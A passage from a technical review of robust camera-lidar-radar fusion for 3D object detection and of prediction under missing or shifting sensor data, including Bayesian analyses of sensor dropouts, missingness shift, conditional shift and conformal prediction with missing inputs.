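Leaving camera loss out of training was also harmful. When the detector was trained with lidar missing from half of the samples and cameras always present, it scored 34.8 without cameras. The standard detector, trained with no simulated sensor loss, scored 56.2 without cameras, so training for one failure can make a model worse at handling another.

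### The most that the cameras can supply

The camera-only detector from the first phase scores 32.6 on its own, almost the same as Grace-BEV without lidar. CMT (Yan and colleagues) and UniBEV (Wang and colleagues) show the same pattern. In the table, "combined" means a detector trained on both sensors.

| Design | Combined, no lidar | Camera-only | Combined, no cameras | Lidar-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
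| Grace-BEV | 32.8 | 32.6 | 63.6 | – |
| CMT | 38.3 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| UniBEV | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 57.8 |

Each combined detector comes within 2.3 points of one built for the remaining sensor alone, and it can't do much better. When the lidar fails, the output depends only on the images, so the combined detector can't outperform the best possible camera-only detector. The air thermometer set a similar limit on estimates of the road temperature.

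Cameras score lower largely because they are bad at judging distance. For a car 40 metres away, a 6% error puts the detected position 2.4 metres from the true one, so the detection counts under only one of the four distance limits.

Without lidar, Grace-BEV therefore performs about as well as its camera network allows, but it still loses more than half of its score. A better camera detector or a third kind of sensor might recover the lost score, but better merging can't.

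### What other designs assume about the failure

Zhang and colleagues retrained several other detectors on nuScenes for comparison.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

CMT, MoME and MEFormer perform better than the other models when lidar is lost, but this probably has little to do with how they handle failures. MoME and MEFormer build on CMT, whose camera-only version scores 8 points higher than the camera-only version of Grace-BEV. All three also have about twice as many parameters as Grace-BEV.

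CMT labels every piece of image and lidar data with its position in space, then gathers relevant information from both sensors for each candidate object, without merging the data into one map. This design alone doesn't prevent a collapse, since CMT scored 0.0 on cameras alone after ordinary training. When Yan and colleagues included some single-sensor samples in training, the camera-only score rose to 38.3, and the score with both sensors rose slightly, from 69.1 to 70.3. The training assumes that a sensor is either fully present or absent.

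MEFormer, from *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024), trains CMT's decoder, the part that turns features into boxes, to extract as much information as possible from each sensor separately. This is meant to reduce the decoder's reliance on lidar.

UniBEV avoids placeholder zeros by averaging the lidar and camera maps with learned weights for each feature. Suppose a feature is 0.8 in the lidar map and 0.6 in the camera map, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.74. If the lidar fails, the camera's weight becomes 1 and the result is 0.6. Replacing the lidar feature with zero and keeping the same weights would give 0.18. This reweighting works only if the system detects that the lidar has failed.

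Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, make the same assumption. Their detector takes a plain average of the two maps when both sensors are present and otherwise passes the remaining map through unchanged. It scored 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 without cameras and 20.0 without lidar. The score without lidar may be low because they froze the image network, so it never adapted to working alone.

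The detector treats a sensor as present if it still sends data, however bad, and averages that data in. In tests with fog, blur, fewer lidar beams and misaligned sensors, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its normal performance on average, compared with 74.9% for the standard detector.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MoME, which has three decoders, one for images, one for lidar and one for both. A router picks a decoder for each candidate object based on the data around that object, so MoME doesn't need a separate signal showing which sensor has failed. Taking the most confident decoder's answer instead performs badly, scoring 33.4 even when both sensors work, because the confidence scores of separately trained decoders aren't comparable.

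Choosing a decoder for each object helps when only part of the view is missing. When Park and colleagues limited the lidar to the 120 degrees ahead of the car, MoME's router sent 62% of the candidates to the camera decoder and the rest to the combined one. MoME scored 50.6 in this test, against 43.9 for CMT. Grace-BEV uses one α for the whole scene, so its router can't treat areas with and without lidar differently. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation.

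However, MoME's router learned only from complete sensor failures, and it mostly doesn't respond when a sensor still works but has become unreliable. It used the combined decoder for 99% of candidates in simulated fog and 95% in simulated snow, about the same as in clear weather.

One response is to train the model on partly hidden inputs. *CCF* (2026) compares several ways of hiding data during training, and tests them on different kinds of driving data. Removing a whole sensor or hiding the same regions from both sensors gave limited gains. Hiding complementary parts, so that one sensor could make up for the other, improved results consistently.

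### When both sensors get worse

A damaged sensor can do more harm than a missing one. *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan's (2026) overview of his own research, describes systems that did worse with a corrupted sensor than they would have with the healthy one alone. His remedy estimates how uncertain the image features are and gives unreliable ones less weight. Under sensor failures, its score on a related task fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for a strong alternative.

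The same problem appears in Zhang and colleagues' simulated snow, which disturbs the images, removes some lidar points and adds false ones, at five levels of severity. At the fourth level, a lidar-only detector scored 11.9 and the standard combined detector only 7.0, so adding the images made detection worse. Grace-BEV scored 12.1. At the fifth level, every detector in the comparison scored below 3, with or without protection. All of these designs rely on one sensor to make up for the other, and at that level neither provided enough information.

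Grace-BEV still outperformed the standard detector in milder conditions. It scored 55.4 to the standard detector's 50.0 in the heaviest simulated fog, and 44.0 to 37.4 in the heaviest rain.

Park and colleagues also tested MoME on real rain and night scenes from nuScenes, with less clear results. In rain it had the highest score in the comparison, 72.2, but this was slightly above its score on all scenes, so the rain can't have disturbed the sensors much. At night it scored 43.0, below the 45.1 of GraphBEV, which is one of the detectors that fall to 0.0 without lidar. Protection against a lost sensor gave no clear benefit in the dark, where the cameras still deliver images, but poor ones.

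### Adding radar

Radar can help when bad weather degrades cameras and lidar together. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) combines all three. The network divides each sensor's feature map into patches and converts the features to a common form. At each patch, it compares the sensors' features with a learned reference and gives more weight to those that match it. Training minimizes the sum of the errors for all seven combinations of sensors, so the same network can run with any combination. The method relies on a failing sensor's features looking different from a healthy sensor's, but they may not if the false reading is plausible.

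Paek and Kong tested the method on K-Radar, a set of recordings that includes real fog, rain, sleet and snow. The table gives average precision for sedans. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 30%. These scores aren't comparable with those from nuScenes.

| Sensors in use | All conditions | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 65.8 |
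| Damaged camera, lidar and radar | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| Camera, damaged lidar and radar | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Lidar alone | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar alone | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Camera alone | 14.8 | – |

Damaging the camera lowers the score by only 1.7 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the camera scores just 14.8 alone and so had little to contribute. Damaging the lidar, the best single sensor overall, lowers the score by 20 points.

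The heavy snow results are better evidence for adding a third sensor. In heavy snow, lidar alone and radar alone each score about 55, and together they reach 65.4, so each must detect cars that the other misses. Heavy snow lowered the lidar's score much less here than in the simulation, where a lidar-only detector fell from 56.3 to 1.3. The data sets and scores differ, but the heaviest simulated snow is probably far worse than anything in these recordings.

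### Few data sets and few real failures

Most of the failures in these tests are simulated. A program deletes the lidar points or sets the images to black, and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Real faults can be more complicated. A loose cable might deliver half of each lidar sweep, or a knock might turn the lidar by 5 degrees, which shifts the measured position of a car 40 metres away by about 3.5 metres. Zhang and colleagues tested rotations of up to 5 degrees and delays between the sensors, and report that Grace-BEV still outperformed the standard detector. These faults were also simulated, and they call for tests on real weather recordings.

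K-Radar contains one kind of real sensor failure. In one example, snow had built up on the lidar during heavy snowfall and blocked its view of vehicles ahead. Paek and Kong show this as an illustration, while their example of a broken lidar is simulated.

The camera-lidar scores in the tables also all come from one dataset, nuScenes, whose validation set has only 50 minutes of driving, in 150 scenes of 20 seconds. Researchers have competed on those same 50 minutes for years, so a lead of one or two points between designs means little. A more convincing test would be to drive a familiar route with the lidar partly covered in mud or ice, and carry a second, clean lidar to record where the other vehicles were.

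## When failures at use differ from failures in training

A team that hides readings during training decides how often each sensor fails and whether failures are related to the weather. Real failures follow different patterns because cables age, a supplier changes a connector, or the first hard winter brings ice that the test vehicles never encountered. Missingness shift is a change in the missingness mechanism while the world itself stays the same. Roads still freeze as often, and air temperature predicts freezing just as well, but the sensors drop out for different reasons or at different rates.

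### A dropout as evidence of ice

With the air at 3 °C and the road sensor out, the chance of ice is 40%, provided that the failure has nothing to do with the road. Suppose instead that ice tends to block the sensor, so that it fails with probability 0.5 on a frozen road and 0.05 on an unfrozen one. Of 1,000 nights with the air at 3 °C, about 400 are frozen. The sensor fails on 200 of those and on 30 of the other 600, so the chance of ice given a failure is

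200 / (200 + 30) = 0.87

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of ice are 0.67 to 1 before the failure, and the failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.05 = 10. The two failure rates affect the result only through their ratio. If a small heater halved both rates, failures would be half as common, but each would still mean an 87% chance of ice.

A broken cable silences the sensor whether or not the road is icy, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of ice is 40% again. A model trained on failures caused by ice would still report 87% every night. A model trained on random dropouts makes the opposite and more dangerous mistake, reporting 40% when ice is blocking the sensor and the true chance is 87%.

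Causes can also mix. The table adds a loose cable to the ice problem and assumes that the cable fails independently of the weather.

| Nights with a cable fault | Failure rate, frozen road | Failure rate, unfrozen road | Chance of ice given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% | 87% |
| 5% | 53% | 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 24% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

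The operator can watch for this change in warm weather, when no failure can be due to ice. If the sensor used to fail on 5% of warm nights and now fails on 24%, a dropout at 3 °C probably means a 63% chance of ice. (This assumes that an unfrozen road has the same failure rate at any temperature.)

### Whether to use the failure pattern

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. A missingness-conditional prediction is the probability of the outcome given the available readings and the failure pattern, here 87%. A missingness-unconditional prediction uses only the available readings, here 40%. The paper's example is a model that predicts brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Someone with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is evidence of injury and any answer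 is evidence against it.

Using the pattern of failed sensors adds information, so the best possible prediction becomes more accurate, or at least no worse, as long as the failure mechanism stays the same. Predictions that use the pattern are also easier to learn, because every training record comes with its own failure pattern and a program can fit a separate model to each pattern, whatever caused the gaps. The fill-in-then-train procedure that Le Morvan and colleagues analysed also targets predictions that use the pattern.

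The reason to ignore the pattern of missing sensors is that it may change between training and use, which is called missingness shift. The 40% depends only on how roads freeze, so no change in the sensors can make it wrong as a statement about nights with air at 3 °C. But ignoring the pattern also discards any warning that a dropout may contain.

Leaving the failure flag out of the model isn't enough to get this figure, though. Suppose engineers train only on the 770 nights that have a reading. Of those, 200 are frozen, so the model learns 26%.

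| Nights used for training | Estimated chance of ice | Error if ice causes dropouts | Error if a cable does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 230 with a dropout | 87% | none | 47 points too high |
| All 1,000 | 40% | 47 points too low | none |
| The 770 with a reading | 26% | 61 points too low | 14 points too low |

The 26% is wrong in both cases. To learn 40%, the engineers need to know whether the road was also frozen on the dropout nights, or they need records from a period when the sensor never failed. This is harder with many unreliable sensors. Catoire and colleagues show that an unconditional prediction generally depends on how the outcome relates to a reading when that reading was missing, and no record from those times contains both the reading and the outcome. Estimating that relationship requires an assumption about the gaps, usually that they don't depend on the missing values.

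In simulations of five missing-data mechanisms with one unreliable input, methods that used the pattern of missing inputs came close to the best possible error in all five. Standard methods that ignored the pattern missed their own target in two.

The team's results on real data are less convincing. The models predicted severe injury in 678 accident patients at a hospital in Bordeaux, and the team scored them by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, and filling in the missing values without using the pattern scored 0.228. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, so giving everyone a 21.7% risk would score about 0.170. The first method barely beats that and the second does worse, so something probably went wrong in the fitting.

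In the hospital data, the oxygen measurement was missing for 33% of the severely injured patients and 14% of the rest. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the measurement for patients who look stable, but that would tend to produce the opposite pattern. An engineer who assumes what a missing value means without checking could get the direction of its association with the outcome wrong, as well as the size.

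Catoire and colleagues didn't test how much a shift worsens the estimates, but the road example allows a rough answer. In a fleet where some vehicles have the ice problem and others have broken cables, an estimate of 87% has the lower squared error overall if more than half of the dropouts come from vehicles with the ice problem, and 40% does otherwise.

A vehicle can settle this after training. It can learn the 40% from complete records, keep the failure rates of 0.5 and 0.05 in a separate table, and combine them by Bayes' rule when the sensor drops out. If a mechanic finds a broken cable, an engineer can set both rates to the same value without retraining the model. A network trained directly on records with ice-related gaps has no separate failure rates to change. But someone has to know the failure rates, which is realistic for one sensor but not for every combination of 20.

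### When gaps look like readings

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove that a change in sensor failures after training is fairly harmless if the model is told which readings are missing and failures are either random or depend only on readings that are never missing. The problem then reduces to covariate shift, in which inputs occur in different proportions than before but the right output for each input stays the same.

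The reason is a cancellation. If the road sensor fails on a share c of all nights, frozen or not, the chance of ice given a failure is

400c / (400c + 600c) = 40%

for any c above zero. The same happens if weak batteries make the sensor fail more often in cold air, because the failure rate is still equal for frozen and unfrozen roads at the same air temperature. With ice on the sensor, the rates are 0.5 and 0.05 and don't cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the ice problem.

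The model may not have learned the right output for a failure pattern that was rare in training. A pattern that made up one training sample in 21,000 could become common once a cable wears out. The usual remedy is to give such samples more weight in training, in proportion to how much more common they have become.

Often nobody records which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, in a region where at least three quarters of adults were. Most of the others had probably had the vaccine elsewhere, but the records didn't distinguish "not vaccinated" from "unknown". Adding a question to the provider's intake form would suddenly change the data, even though the patients were the same. A vehicle has the same problem if its software writes 0 whenever a packet fails to arrive, because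 0 °C is an ordinary road temperature in winter.

A model that has no record of which readings are missing can become useless when the pattern of sensor failures changes. Suppose two road temperature sensors always agree when both work, but in training the first was nearly always missing and the second nearly always worked. The best linear model puts almost all its weight on the second. If the sensors' failure rates then swap, the model multiplies the only correct readings by a weight near zero, so its estimates stay close to the average and are no better than always predicting the mean.

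It can also do much worse than the mean. Suppose a truck estimates its load from a gauge that drifts with temperature, and that the gauge reads 3 kg too low for every degree above average. A model trained with both sensors working learns to correct this:

load = gauge reading + 3 × (temperature − average temperature)

Suppose the corrected reading typically varies by 10 kg and the temperature by 10 degrees, and the true load differs from the corrected reading by a random 10 kg. If the thermometer fails and the software fills in the average temperature, it no longer corrects for the drift, which is typically 30 kg. The typical error is then √(30² + 10²), or about 32 kg. Always predicting the average load would give a typical error of only √(10² + 10²), or about 14 kg.

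This is a version of Zhou and colleagues' example, in which the ratio of the two squared errors is (b² + 1)/(c² + 1), where b is the size of the correction and c is the size of the real signal. With b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio is 5. Nothing limits b, so the best linear model from training can do arbitrarily worse than predicting the mean. The harm comes from the working gauge, whose readings are misleading without the thermometer. The best linear model for the new situation gives the gauge only a tenth of its former weight. A flag for the missing thermometer wouldn't have helped by itself, because the training data had no gaps and so the flag would never have been on during training.

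Zhou and colleagues offer a correction for gaps that are recorded as zeros and occur at random. Suppose a rain sensor reports rain in 30% of the training records and 24% of the records at use. The true failure rates remain unknown, because a perfect sensor could report rain in 30% of records, and so could one that misses half the rain in a wetter climate. But if the climate hasn't changed, the ratio 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 means that a further 20% of the readings are being lost. Deleting 20% of the sensor's training values at random and retraining gives a model suited to the new rate. If fewer readings are missing at use than in training, deletion can't help, but a formula for linear models still works.

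The table shows average errors on two kinds of artificial data, divided by the variance of the outcome, so that predicting the mean scores 1. The boosted trees are XGBoost models. (The errors are lower than the stated amount of noise would allow, so the experiments probably used less.)

| Model | Two copies of one signal | Two inputs that partly offset each other |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, uncorrected | 1.26 | 1.10 |
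| Linear, corrected | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The correction works very well for linear models. The tree models didn't need it for the duplicated signal, because a flexible model can learn to use whichever copy isn't zero.

On real data, the correction made predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in one hospital's intensive care unit and applied it in another hospital. They measured how often it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The uncorrected model did so 59% of the time and the two corrected versions 54% and 56%, where chance is 50%. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, which would break the method's main assumption. A drier season would cause the same problem for the rain-sensor correction, which cannot distinguish less rain from more failures.

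### One predictor for each failure pattern

Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, tried to prepare a model for changed failure patterns without data from the new situation. Their method, StableMiss, assumes that the relationship between the complete readings and the outcome stays the same, that the model knows which readings are missing, and that the gaps don't depend on the missing values. Under these assumptions, the best predictor for each failure pattern is the same in training and at use, and a shift only changes how often each pattern occurs.

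StableMiss uses one network to set the weights of another according to which sensors have failed, which avoids training a separate predictor for each of the 2^d failure patterns of d sensors. With two identical road sensors, for example, it could learn weights of 0.5 each when both work and a weight of 1 for the working one when the other fails.

Such a network can still learn accidental features of the training gaps. If one cable serves two sensors, they usually fail together, so the network is trained on few records where only one is missing. StableMiss therefore reweights the training records to make the gaps look independent. Suppose that out of 1,000 records, both sensors are missing in 90, only the first in 10, only the second in 10, and neither in 890. Each sensor is missing 10% of the time, so independent failures would give 10, 90, 90 and 810. Records with a single failure would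 get nine times their normal weight, and records with a double failure would get a ninth. StableMiss also penalises very uneven weights, since a model that relies on ten records counted nine times each will learn their noise.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on house sales with about half of the inputs missing, then tested them with different shares missing. The table gives typical errors in thousands of dollars, calculated from the published gaps.

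| Inputs missing at use | StableMiss trained at that rate | StableMiss trained at 50% | Best other method trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 209 | 355 | 423 |
| 30% | 244 | 328 | 391 |
| 50% | 329 | 329 | 398 |
| 70% | 392 | 495 | 552 |
| 90% | 482 | 831 | 952 |

StableMiss had the lowest error of the methods trained with 50% of inputs missing, but its error was higher when only 10% were missing than when half were. A vehicle maker that trains a model heavily on sensor dropouts should therefore also check how it performs when nearly all the sensors work.

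The method also did best on real gaps, in traffic speeds from 1,343 roads in Chengdu, where 37% of the readings were missing in the first half of 2018 and 23% in the second. The method's error was 11.8 km/h, against 14.0 km/h for the next best. This test is closer to what a vehicle would face, although the traffic may have changed along with the gaps between the two halves of the year. Neither test covers ice on a road sensor, where the best predictor for the pattern "road sensor missing" itself changes, from 87% to 40%.

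### Models that avoid unreliable inputs

Another approach is to build a model that rarely needs the missing readings. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, add a penalty to the training error:

training error + α × (share of cases in which the output depends on a missing value)

A larger α makes the model avoid unreliable inputs more strictly. The penalty suits decision trees particularly well because a tree uses only the inputs on the path it takes. In one example, an ordinary tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment starts with a brain scan, which 77% of the patients never had. The penalised tree starts with a memory and reasoning test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had one. It never needs a missing value, and it ranks patients almost as well as the ordinary tree (0.73 against 0.74, where 0.5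 is chance).

Across four data sets, the penalty cut the random forests' dependence on missing values by an average of 70 percentage points, with no clear loss of accuracy. It can't do this when gaps are random and independent. If a model uses the road sensor on 80% of nights and the sensor fails on a random 10% of nights, the output will depend on a missing reading on at least 8% of nights.

The advantage comes from patterns in which readings are missing, so it lasts only as long as those patterns do. Suppose a road sensor saves power by switching on only when the air is below 5 °C. A penalised tree checks the air temperature first and uses the road reading only below 5 °C, so it always has the reading it needs. A software update then lowers the switch-on point to 2 °C. Between 2 and 5 °C, where roads can still freeze, the tree now needs a road reading that is never available. A change in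 the other direction wastes information. If the sensor was unreliable in the prototypes but is excellent in the production version, the tree will still avoid what is now one of its best inputs. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in either direction can spoil the balance, and they leave robustness to future work.

### Testing on the wrong gaps

Engineers usually choose between methods by comparing them on validation data, which they keep out of training. The gaps in those data can mislead them too. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured how much this matters on 64 public data sets. They trained three classifiers on complete sequences, then deleted 5% to 30% of each validation and test sequence. The deletions were either scattered points, as from lost packets, or one continuous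 block, as from a loose connector. They filled every gap with a straight line between the neighbouring values, then picked the classifier that did best on the validation data and checked how well it did on the test data.

Selecting a classifier using data with the wrong type of gap lowered class-averaged accuracy by 1.14 percentage points. The loss was negligible with 5% of the values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30% missing. The selected classifier changed in 35.5% of the comparisons, though often with little effect on accuracy.

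Nearly all of the harm came from validating with blocks of missing values and testing with scattered ones, which lowered the score by 1.84 points. The reverse lowered it by 0.44, too little to distinguish from chance. Blocks are probably the harsher condition, because straight-line interpolation restores a single lost value much better than a long stretch. Here the harsher validation, which an engineer might choose to be safe, favoured the wrong classifier for the easier gaps. The losses are modest, and the study compared only three classifiers and used one way of filling gaps. It also kept the share of missing values the same in validation and testing, while a real shift could change both the share and the type.

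Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios for medical prediction models, including some in which the missingness mechanism changed between development and validation. They conclude that if a model will run with missing inputs, its developers must fill the gaps in development and validation with the same method that it will use in practice. Other combinations generally gave biased estimates of its performance.

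A common statistical method, for instance, uses the known outcome to help fill in missing inputs. In validation, the program would estimate a missing road temperature partly from the fact that the road was icy. It can't do that in actual use, because the ice is what it has to predict.

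## When the missing readings no longer relate to the others as before

Zhou and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both propose remedies for changed failure patterns, and both assume that only the sensors have changed. Zhu and colleagues add that without any knowledge of the new conditions, a model's error can be arbitrarily large. Conditional shift breaks the assumption both groups make, because it changes p(missing | observed), the relation that a system uses to infer a failed sensor's reading.

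Suppose the vehicle's records come from a cloudy region and it now drives under clear skies. Roads lose more heat on clear nights, so they are 4 °C colder than in the records at the same air temperature. Then a broken cable disconnects the road sensor. With the air at 3 °C, the mean road temperature is −3.25 °C instead of 0.75 °C. If the spread is still 3.05 °C, the chance of ice is 86%, but the system still outputs 40%.

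### Why the surviving readings can't reveal the change

Write o for the observed readings and m for the missing ones. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(o, m) = p(o) × p(m | o)

A second world can have the same p(o) but any other conditional distribution, q(m | o), in place of p(m | o). In the example, p describes the cloudy region and q describes the clear one, and air temperature has the same distribution in both.

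1. The new world is a valid distribution, because q(m | o) adds up to 1 for every o.
2. Adding up over all values of m leaves p(o) in both worlds, so any set of surviving readings is equally probable in each. This is also true of a whole winter of readings, because o can stand for all of them together.
3. A test for the shift, however clever, uses only o and perhaps some random numbers. It therefore gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds.

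So a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of cloudy nights will also raise the alarm on 5% of clear ones, which makes it useless. Neither more data nor a larger network helps. If an engineer put the odds of a clear sky at 1 to 3 beforehand, the surviving readings leave those odds unchanged.

Machine learning researchers know this result well, but they usually state it about the outcome to be predicted rather than a missing reading. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without outcomes, a test can detect a change only if the inputs change too.

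Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts the limit in a form that also covers changes that leave a slight trace. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so if the surviving readings in the two worlds are a distance δ apart,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ δ

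When δ = 0.1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 15% of the shifts. When δ = 0, no test does better than chance.

Whether a change counts as conditional shift depends on which sensors the vehicle has. If the vehicle measured cloud cover and its records included some clear nights, the model could learn how roads behave under both cloudy and clear skies. Moving to a clear region would then only make clear nights more common. That is covariate shift, which is visible in the readings and can be corrected by reweighting. Adding a sensor for the hidden cause can therefore turn conditional shift into covariate shift, which no analysis of the existing readings can do.

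### What an assumed limit on the shift allows

Engineers who can't detect a shift can still assume a limit on its size and calculate the range of results that limit allows. If the mean road temperature may have moved by up to 4 degrees in either direction, it lies between −3.25 and 4.75 °C, and the chance of ice ranges from 86% at the lower temperature to 6% at the higher.

A more general bound doesn't require knowing what form the shift takes. If the true conditional distribution differs from the learned one by at most ε in total variation, the definition of that distance gives

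| q(event | o) − p(event | o) | ≤ ε

so the chance of ice is within ε of 40%. The table compares the two kinds of limit, using for each shift the ε that corresponds to it.

| Largest shift in the mean | Chance of ice | ε | Chance of ice, knowing only ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 1 degree | 28–53% | 0.13 | 27–53% |
| 2 degrees | 18–66% | 0.26 | 15–66% |
| 4 degrees | 6–86% | 0.49 | 0–89% |

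The general bound also covers averaged predictions. If an output always lies between a lowest and a highest value, its average can change by at most ε times the difference between them. The vehicle that stops in 30 metres on a bare road and 90 on ice had an averaged prediction of 54 metres. With ε = 0.1, the correct average lies between 48 and 60. A quantity without limits has no such bound, because moving even 1% of the probability far enough can change the average by any amount.

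A range of 6% to 86% is wide, but it represents the uncertainty better than a single figure of 40%. Engineers can narrow it only with information from outside the surviving readings. If they know that a quarter of the nights on the new route are clear and the rest resemble the records, the chance of ice is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 86%, or about 52%. They can also estimate the limit by comparing complete records from several regions and winters, but a relation that varied by at most 4 degrees across three regions might still vary by 6 in a fourth.

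### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction seems to avoid such assumptions. It puts an interval around a model's estimate that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%, for any model and any shape of distribution.

Engineers set aside calibration records that weren't used in training, one for each night, and measure the model's error on each. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next night is exchangeable with the calibration nights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the margin 90% of the time. Exchangeable means that shuffling the new night in among the old ones wouldn't change their joint probability.

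Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that the guarantee still holds when inputs are missing, for any missingness mechanism and almost any rule for filling the gaps, as long as the records are exchangeable. But it holds only on average over all failure patterns. If the road sensor is out on one night in ten, the intervals can contain the true value 95% of the time when it works and only 45% of the time when it doesn't, and the average is still 90%.

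In the braking-distance example, the formula subtracts half a metre per degree of road temperature. Suppose the true distance differs from the formula by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. When the road sensor fails, the unknown road temperature adds 0.5² × 9.31 = 2.33 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 1.82 metres. If failures are rare, the calibration records come almost entirely from nights when the sensor works, so the margin is too small for nights when it fails.

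| Situation | Margin | True distance inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | ±1.6 m | 90% |
| Road sensor out, same margin | ±1.6 m | 63% |
| Road sensor out, margin calibrated for that failure | ±3.0 m | 90% |
| The same margin, roads 4 degrees colder | ±3.0 m | 71% |

To get the larger margin, Zaffran and colleagues delete readings from the calibration records until they have the same gaps as the new case, then measure the errors again. Their exact version uses only records whose gaps all occur in the new case too. A nested version keeps every record, but its intervals are wider and it needs an extra assumption. The exact version guarantees 90% coverage for each failure pattern separately, provided that readings go missing completely at random and that the outcome depends on the readings but not on the failure itself. The first condition does not hold when ice on the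 road sensor causes the gaps.

They tested both versions on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting blood platelet levels from seven inputs. Coverage was closer to 90% for each pattern than with ordinary conformal prediction. However, they left out the seven patterns with 200 patients or fewer because coverage is hard to measure on so few. A vehicle most needs the guarantee when the pattern is rare.

A later result shows how hard those rare patterns are. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, consider any method that promises 90% coverage for every pattern without assumptions about the data. For a pattern with probability P and n calibration and training records, such a method must output an infinitely wide interval with a probability of at least

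0.9 − P × √(n + 1)

For a pattern that occurs once in 21,000 samples, 10,000 records give 0.895, so the method is almost as uninformative as it can be. The proof again compares two worlds that are identical except during the rare failure, when the outcome in one of them could be anywhere. The records hardly ever contain that failure, so they can't be used to distinguish the worlds, and a method that must be right in both has to allow for any outcome. Assuming only that gaps are random doesn't solve this problem, nor does assuming only that the failure has no influence on the outcome. A useful guarantee for every pattern needs restrictions on both the gaps and their influence on the outcome.

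Several newer methods try to handle more kinds of missing readings. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps in the calibration records with plausible values, delete the readings that are missing in the new case, and then weight each record to correct for the difference between filled-in and real data. They prove coverage for each failure pattern under any missingness mechanism, including ice on the sensor, and report narrower intervals than earlier methods. However, the weights have to be estimated, and there are few real records to estimate them from when a failure pattern is rare. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) keeps only calibration records that remain comparable with the new case, and *Beyond Imputation* (2026) uses decision trees to build prediction sets that account for the failure pattern. *Distribution-Free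 Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) applies conformal prediction to virtual sensors.

None of this protects against conditional shift. Fan and colleagues assume that calibration and test records come from the same distribution, and Zaffran and colleagues assume at least that they are exchangeable. In the last row of the table, the true braking distance is now 2 metres longer on average. Nearly all of the 29% of misses are true distances above the interval's upper limit, which is the dangerous direction.

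Reweighting for covariate shift doesn't repair this either, because the weights depend only on the observed readings. If nights below freezing made up 10% of the calibration records and make up 40% of the nights in use, each of those records gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 2/3. But if air temperatures under clear skies have the same distribution as in the records, every weight is 1 and the interval doesn't change. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, use a similar weighting to train models that fill gaps, for cases where the chance of a gap depends on observed readings. In simulations, it lowered the typical error by 3% on average.

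Assuming a limit on the change does give a weaker guarantee. If the new conditions differ from the old by at most ε in total variation, coverage falls by at most ε. For the 4-degree shift, the guaranteed coverage is only 41%, well below the actual 71%. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that anyone who wants well-calibrated predictions has to be extremely careful when the process that produces the data changes between training and use.

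### Checks that catch some shifts

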